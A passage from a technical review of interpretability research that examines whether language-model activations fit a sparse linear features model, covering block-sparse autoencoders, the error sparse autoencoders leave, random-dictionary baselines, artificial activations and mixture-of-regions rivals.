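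The restriction made SASA somewhat less accurate. When Dalili and Mahdavi replaced GPT-2's activations with SASA's reconstructions, the model kept 98.7% of its ability to predict the next token, compared with 99.6% to 99.7% for ordinary autoencoders of the same size. SASA was better at keeping concepts together. Dalili and Mahdavi found the block that best detected a family of words, such as weekdays, and tried to identify which member was present from the block's strengths. This worked 86.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the best ordinary autoencoder, which could use up to six directions. But predictions of when a block would be active, based on written explanations, were less accurate for SASA (83.2%, against 86.3% to 88.4%), perhaps because a block covers several related things.

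They also steered Mistral-7B with these blocks. Removing the month block's subspace from an activation lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%, and adding a vector from that subspace to activations on other prompts raised it from 5.6% to 78.7%. These results show that the block affects whether the model names a month, but they leave open whether position within the block determines which month. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this by moving activations around the rings for days and months, which changed the model's calendar predictions.

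In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) developed similar methods for vision models, called block-sparse featurizers. On synthetic sums of known shapes, single blocks explained 93% to 97% of the variance in each shape's contribution, while an ordinary autoencoder's best match explained about 53%. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) reports that the ordinary autoencoder did worse even when it could combine as many of its best directions as a block contains.

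Fel and colleagues derive block sparsity as the best choice for sums of manifolds, but they assume that each active feature is spread evenly over a ball in its subspace. This is the filling claim applied to blocks, and a feature that lies on a circle violates it. The derivation supports looking for subspaces, but it is not evidence about the shapes inside them.

On DINOv3, a vision model, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the most compact description of the activations. When Fel and colleagues allowed 16 dimensions per block, the average stable rank was still about 3. Stable rank is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction, so it can understate how many dimensions a curve spans. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, one block's contribution traced a closed loop as Fel and colleagues rotated a synthetic curve in the input image through 360 degrees.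 Three pairs of directions carried 59%, 18% and 12% of the loop's variance. If each pair splits its share equally, the stable rank is only about 3.4, although the loop is locally one-dimensional and spans at least six dimensions.

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) independently found that blocks reduce splitting but do not eliminate it. They mixed 64 line segments and 64 curved shapes in 128 dimensions, four at a time. Blocks of three dimensions explained 77% of the variance on average, compared with 36% for single directions and 65% for single directions regrouped after training. Some curved shapes still split across two blocks, usually in nearly perpendicular directions. Splitting persisted when there were exactly as many blocks as shapes. When eight blocks could be active instead of four, every shape was split.

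They reduced the problem by preventing blocks with overlapping subspaces from being active together, which raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. In the opposite error, up to three unrelated line segments shared one three-dimensional block. Allowing blocks of different sizes should have prevented this, but none of the four training rules they tried matched block sizes to the shapes. A learned three-dimensional block may therefore contain one curved concept, part of a larger one, or several ordinary directions, and we can't tell which from its size alone.

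## Observations that would refute the model, and how well it fits so far

The predictions in the previous sections all assume $x = Da + \text{noise}$. This equation can fit any dataset with one active feature per activation ($k = 1$) if the dictionary has a column for every activation. Such a dictionary would usually fail on new activations, but a large enough one would fit those too, whatever their shape. To test the model, we therefore have to fix the dictionary size, $k$ and the permitted error in advance. Proposed tests and calculations below that have no named source are not from published work.

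### How much a dictionary can fit by chance

Suppose activations were directionless noise, meaning vectors whose entries are independent and have equal variance. In the running example (d = 768, m = 16,384, k = 32), any fixed set of 32 dictionary columns spans a subspace that contains on average 32/768, or about 4%, of such a vector's squared length. The best of the roughly $10^{99}$ possible sets contains much more. We can bound this share by multiplying the number of sets by the probability that a given set reaches it. The bound shows that no dictionary of this size can explain more than about 54% of the noise's variance.

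Explaining 90% with 32 active features would take at least 600 billion directions, and explaining 99% would take about $10^{23}$. The bound that Dalili and Mahdavi proved for a single feature accounts for this growth. If we treat the whole activation space as one 768-dimensional feature, halving the error multiplies the required number of directions by about $2^{(768-32)/32} = 2^{23}$, or 8 million.

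With m and k fixed, the equation therefore rules out a great deal. But beating the 54% limit would show only that activations are not noise that varies equally in all directions. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes them easier to fit even if they have no sparse structure. A stronger test would compare the fit with that of a dictionary trained on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the activations.

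One testable version of the containment claim is that a dictionary of 16,384 directions, trained on activations from one collection of text, explains at least 95% of the variance of activations from another, using at most 32 features per activation. This version also requires that a dictionary of the same size do clearly worse on the matching Gaussian cloud.

### Five contradicting observations

| Observation | Test | Possible adjustment | What it counts against |
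|---|---|---|---|
| Activations with the same support lie on a curve | Plot the strengths of a few features over the inputs where all are active, and check what the reconstruction misses | Let strengths depend on one another, or add directions | Freely varying strengths if the curve stays in the piece; containment if it leaves |
| Pieces with overlapping supports share no directions | Fit a subspace to each group of inputs and measure the smallest angle between them | Split the shared feature into several | A single dictionary |
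| A feature's direction changes between regions | Estimate the direction separately in different kinds of text | Add features for combinations | A single dictionary |
| Local dimension does not rise with the number of active features | Compare the two across many activations | Let strengths vary together | Freely varying strengths |
| Error stops falling as the dictionary grows | Hold k fixed and measure the error on new data | Raise k, or treat the rest as noise | Containment at that k |

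The weekday circle contradicts the assumption that feature strengths vary freely, but it lies exactly within a two-dimensional subspace, so its curvature is not evidence against the subspaces themselves. A curve that leaves its subspace is a more serious problem for the model and is harder to detect. Suppose a feature's contribution turns by 20 degrees as it grows from weak to strong. A fixed direction halfway between the two extremes is never more than 10 degrees off, so it misses at most about 3% of the contribution's squared length. Someone defending the model could remove even this error by adding a second direction.

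Such a repair would not work for features that need a new direction for every input. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites a possible example from small recurrent networks, where Csordás and colleagues found "onion-like" features that do not lie in a linear subspace of their own. If features like these were common in language models, they would be evidence against any sparse linear model.

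Shared directions distinguish the model from a union of unrelated flat pieces. Under the model, the subspaces for passages about dogs in French and passages about dogs in German both contain the "dog" direction, so the smallest angle between them should be close to zero. Two unrelated pieces in the running example are typically about 66 degrees apart. If the French and German subspaces were that far apart, a defender could try to save the model by replacing "dog" with "dog in French" and "dog in German". Doing this for 1,000 concepts in 50 contexts would turn 1,050 directions into 50,000, so setting a limit on dictionary size in advance restricts how often a defender can do it.

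The same adjustment can be made if a direction changes between regions, but an apparent change could also be a sampling error. Suppose we estimate a direction by subtracting the average activation without the feature from the average with it. If the true direction stays the same, the feature has strength 0.5, and the other variation has a typical length of 3, two estimates using 1,000 passages per average will be about 21 degrees apart. With 100,000 passages per average, the difference falls to about 2 degrees. Other features can also shift the estimate. "Dog" might usually occur with "home" in fiction and with "attack" in news, so the test has to control for features that occur together.

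If local dimension did not rise with the number of active features, that would count only against the assumption that feature strengths vary independently. The result would also be hard to interpret, because sparse autoencoders use redundant directions for curved features. Plotting the strengths of a few common features would be a more practical test.

A single dictionary could pass all of these tests and still leave a large error, so researchers have studied the fifth observation most directly.

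### The error that sparse autoencoders leave

Engels, Smith and Tegmark started from a result by Gao and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders of increasing size. A power law plus a constant best fit the autoencoders' reconstruction error, so the error seemed to level off above zero. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations might contain a denser component, such as Gaussian noise, that sparse features cannot describe.

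To find out what this error contains, Engels and colleagues fitted linear functions that predict it from the activations in Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 150,000 activations for fitting and 97,000 others for testing. The functions usually explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the squared length of the error. They explained 15% to 72% of the error vector itself, depending on the autoencoder, and they explained less of it when the dictionary was larger.

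If an autoencoder's dictionary lacks a feature, the resulting error would be linearly predictable from the activation. When the missing feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, projecting the activation onto that direction recovers the missing part exactly. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest that the linearly predictable error includes features the autoencoder has not yet learned.

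They call the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, its share of the activations' variance stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, when the number of active features was held fixed. It fell when more features could be active. The large and small autoencoders also tended to do badly on the same tokens.

A dense component would leave an almost constant error as the dictionary grows. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, like that of Gemma 2 9B's activations, making the dictionary ten times larger with 60 active features can reduce the unexplained part of noise with no preferred direction by only about 7%. The flat trend is therefore compatible with the sparse-features model if we count the remaining error as noise, but the model also requires this noise to be small.

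Engels and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that the nonlinear error is just noise. They found that removing either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error increased the language model's prediction loss in proportion to the part's size, whereas removing something that carried no information should do little harm. They also reduced the nonlinear error using the outputs of autoencoders from earlier layers, which would be difficult if the error were fresh random noise in each layer.

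However, linear features can also produce nonlinear error. Suppose an autoencoder sometimes activates "puppy" when the language model has activated "dog". The error then jumps whenever the autoencoder switches between them, and no linear function can reproduce these jumps, even though both features are straight lines. Engels and colleagues tested part of this explanation by searching for better sparse codes with the same dictionary. The search reduced the nonlinear error only slightly, so poor encoding probably doesn't explain most of it, though the dictionary itself could still be wrong.

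A new autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part of the error reconstructed its data less well than one trained on the other part, and its features were harder to interpret. This suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer ordinary sparse features, but the remainder could be dense, curved or the result of a poor dictionary.

The assumption that few features are active at once may also need an exception. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies autoencoder directions that are active on more than 10% of tokens and argues that they are real features. The model could accommodate a few of these by treating them like the always-on features described earlier. Hundreds of them would give the pieces a much higher dimension, and a small k would no longer describe the activations.

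### Comparisons with random dictionaries

Low error would not show that an autoencoder had found the true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested this on artificial data with 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all among the most common, while the TopK design recovered 43%.

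When the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active features instead of the number for each input, found only 3 of the 3,200.

These scores are less surprising given how many directions are packed into the space. If we draw 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, choose the 20 best aligned with a random vector and set their strengths to fit it as closely as possible, they explain roughly 70% of the vector's squared length. An autoencoder can therefore reach 71% on such data without finding the right directions.

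Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on activations from Gemma-2-2B, which have 2,304 entries. Each autoencoder had 73,728 directions, with about 160 active at a time. They compared these autoencoders with versions that kept the dictionary at or near its random starting point. The table also includes two calculated values for noise of the same size with no preferred direction.

| Data | Dictionary | Variance explained |
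|---|---|---|
| Directionless noise | Random, using the best-aligned directions | About 45% |
| Directionless noise | Best possible | At most 73% |
| Gemma activations | Random and fixed | 58% |
| Gemma activations | Cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start | 79% |
| Gemma activations | Fully trained | 85% |

The restricted dictionary in the fourth row also scored close to the trained one on other tests. In one, a language model described each direction from examples and then predicted which other passages would activate it. For the BatchTopK design, the predictions were 88% accurate for the restricted dictionary and 90% for the trained one. On a test of how well a single direction detects a concept, the restricted dictionary scored 0.69 and the trained one 0.72. On a test of editing one fact without changing others, they scored 0.73 and 0.72, respectively.

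The restricted dictionary could have learned a lot, however, so it would be misleading to call it random. The cosine limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so a direction that starts perpendicular to a true feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. The typical cosine between two random directions in 2,304 dimensions is only about 0.02.

The fixed random dictionary, a clearer baseline, explained 27 percentage points less variance than the trained one and scored only 0.57 to 0.62 on the editing test, so training finds structure in the activations. The trained dictionary also explained more variance than the 73% limit for directionless noise. But it could exceed that limit because the activations vary more in some directions than in others, and these experiments did not include a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as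 a criticism of current evaluations rather than a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

Poor results from an autoencoder do not refute the model either, because they can occur even when the data come from a sparse dictionary. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated large artificial datasets in which the features are linear by construction, but some occur together and some depend on others. Autoencoders trained on these datasets showed the same gap between good reconstruction and poor recovery of individual directions.

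Even a correct direction may not be active when its feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) compared an autoencoder's directions with 22 known features in a toy model. A well-trained autoencoder had a close match for every feature, but two of the matching directions were never active when the feature was present. One cause was that some features were opposites of each other, and Bal's test for a match ignored the sign of the direction while the encoder allowed only positive strengths. In GPT-2, Bal found matches for only 7 of 83 concepts, and one of those 7 had the same problem. This is a small study by one researcher, but it shows why a test of the model should check the supports as well as the directions.

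For the real language models GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) relies mainly on agreement between separate training runs, a criterion Song and colleagues also used. This criterion would detect fixed random dictionaries, because two independent ones have no close matches. High agreement would still not prove that the directions are correct, since every run could produce the same error.

### Building artificial activations

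If the model is right, it should be possible to build realistic activations from dictionary features. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues tried this in an early layer (*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, 2024). They took a real activation and replaced its active features with others, keeping the same strengths. In one version, each new feature was active about as often across the dataset as the one it replaced. In a more structured version, the new features also had similar angles to the strongest feature in the activation.

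They tested the artificial activations by moving a real activation towards each one in 100 small steps and measuring the change in GPT-2's final layer. The output usually changed little at first and then jumped. The table gives the average step at which the output changed fastest, and a distance between the distribution of these steps and the distribution for real targets (0 means identical).

| Target | Average step | Distance from real targets |
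|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.1 | 0 |
| Artificial, matched angles | 43.5 | 0.11 |
| Artificial, matched frequency only | 49.6 | 0.28 |
| Gaussian with the same mean and covariance | 52.5 | 0.45 |

Matching the angles made the artificial activations behave much more like real ones. Part of the improvement arose because the activations matched only on frequency lay further from the starting activation. The gap narrowed when Giglemiani and colleagues made the step size proportional to the distance.

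In a second experiment, Giglemiani and colleagues moved away from the artificial activations in random directions. Real activations lie on a plateau, where small changes have little effect on the output. The plateaus around artificial activations were weaker, even with matched angles. They report that errors in the autoencoder's reconstruction contributed little to this difference.

These results count against the idea that any combination of features gives a normal activation. They don't contradict containment, which can hold even if many combinations never occur. For example, replacing "French" and "dog" with two features of similar frequency could produce a passage in German and Japanese at once. A better test of the filling claim would keep an observed support and change only the strengths, within the ranges seen in real text. If these activations also lacked plateaus, the strengths would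 probably not vary freely.

Engels and colleagues describe a related dispute over reconstructions. Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its reconstruction harmed GPT-2's predictions more than a random change of the same size. Later studies instead compared the reconstruction with a change along the difference between two random activations, and the gap disappeared. The harm was therefore not unusually large for a change in a realistic direction.

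Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, on a billion activations from Llama. The diffusion model assumes neither sparse features nor a dictionary. For Llama 1B, its samples were closer to real activations than sparse-autoencoder reconstructions were, with a Fréchet distance of 0.53 compared with 1.99. The distance for a second sample of real activations was 0.22.

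However, the Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances. A reconstruction loses any variance it doesn't explain, so its covariance is wrong, while a Gaussian cloud with the right covariance would get a nearly perfect score. The diffusion model also increased Llama 8B's prediction loss by only 0.05, compared with 0.20 for an autoencoder, but it started from partly noisy copies of the full activations, while the autoencoder reconstructed each one from a few features. Luo and colleagues' results show that the reconstructions are imperfect, but not that activations lack a sparse description.

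A Gaussian cloud also describes activations poorly. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) tested Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. Natural activations usually grew slightly in length as they passed through a layer, while samples from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance often shrank. In each model's best layer, this difference separated the two with scores from 0.965 to 0.997, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

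Finlayson and colleagues also moved along a circular arc from one natural activation to another, and found a region in between where small movements led to large changes in later layers. They found no such region between pairs of artificial activations. The sparse-features model could explain this. If two activations have no features in common, the point halfway between them has 2k active features and so lies outside the k-sparse union. But points between separate clusters would also be unusual, and none of the study's artificial activations came from a dictionary. The experiment is therefore evidence against a single Gaussian cloud, but it doesn't establish whether the structure is sparse.

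### Local subspaces and a rival model

Dalili and Mahdavi compared a single subspace with a collection of smaller ones, using activations from the middle of GPT-2. They divided 120,000 activations into 256 clusters and fitted a 16-dimensional subspace to each cluster. They reconstructed 30,000 new activations, each from a combination of up to 16 of these subspaces, so each reconstruction used at most 256 dimensions. This explained 84.0% of the variance, while a single 256-dimensional subspace explained 74.5%.

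The better fit suggests that different activations vary in different directions, as they would on a union of flat pieces. But part of the gain could come from being able to choose the best-fitting subspaces for each activation. On directionless noise with 768 dimensions, a single 256-dimensional subspace explains 33% of the variance, while the 16 best-aligned of 256 random subspaces explain roughly 48%. The unexplained variance fell by 37% in GPT-2, compared with about 22% for the noise. A better search could reduce this difference, so the result is only moderate evidence for a union.

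This result is not evidence that the pieces come from one dictionary of single features, because the fitting procedure gave each cluster its own 16 directions and did not require clusters to share any. A sparse dictionary could produce such clusters, but so could unrelated local subspaces. Every activation is reconstructed from the same pool of 256 subspaces, so the final reconstruction is mathematically a dictionary of 4,096 directions in blocks of 16, not a pure union of unrelated pieces.

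The comparison would be sharper if each activation could use only one local subspace. We could then check whether subspaces for related clusters share directions, and whether a dictionary with fewer directions fits new activations equally well.

Mixtures of factor analyzers are a more developed rival. A factor analyzer describes a region by a centre, a few directions of variation around it, and noise. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted mixtures of up to 32,000 regions to activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with ten directions per region. In region i, an activation has the form

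$$x = \mu_i + W_i z + \text{noise},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the centre, the columns of $W_i$ are the region's directions and $z$ gives the position along them. Some regions cover a broad topic, such as films, while others cover a single word in different contexts. A complex concept often covers several neighbouring regions.

Shafran and colleagues show that the whole mixture can also be written as one large dictionary containing every centre and direction. With 32,000 regions, this dictionary has 352,000 columns, and an activation that clearly belongs to one region uses only 11 of them. This is another reason why containment alone is too weak a test. Unlike in the sparse-features model, no two regions share a column, so a feature has no fixed direction that carries over from one region to another.

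Shafran and colleagues compared the mixtures with sparse autoencoders on two practical tasks. The mixtures were better at locating the parts of an activation that control a particular behaviour. In most settings, moving activations towards a region's centre also changed the model's output more effectively than using autoencoder features, and typically scored about twice as high for coherence and relevance. They also report that about 75% of the active autoencoder features were not directly interpretable from the context. These results favour regions as a practical tool, but a method can be useful for controlling a model without being the best description of the shape of its activations.

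New combinations of familiar concepts would distinguish the two models more clearly. Suppose a text has ten independent properties, each with ten possible values. A sparse dictionary can represent all $10^{10}$ combinations with 100 directions, while a mixture that gives each combination its own region needs $10^{10}$ regions. One could remove all passages with certain combinations from the training data, fit both models with the same number of parameters, and compare their errors on the missing passages. The sparse-features model predicts that its dictionary will still fit these passages, because it has already learned directions for the separate properties. If the dictionary's error rose sharply on new combinations while a mixture needed only a few extra examples to fit them, that would be evidence that directions are specific to particular regions.
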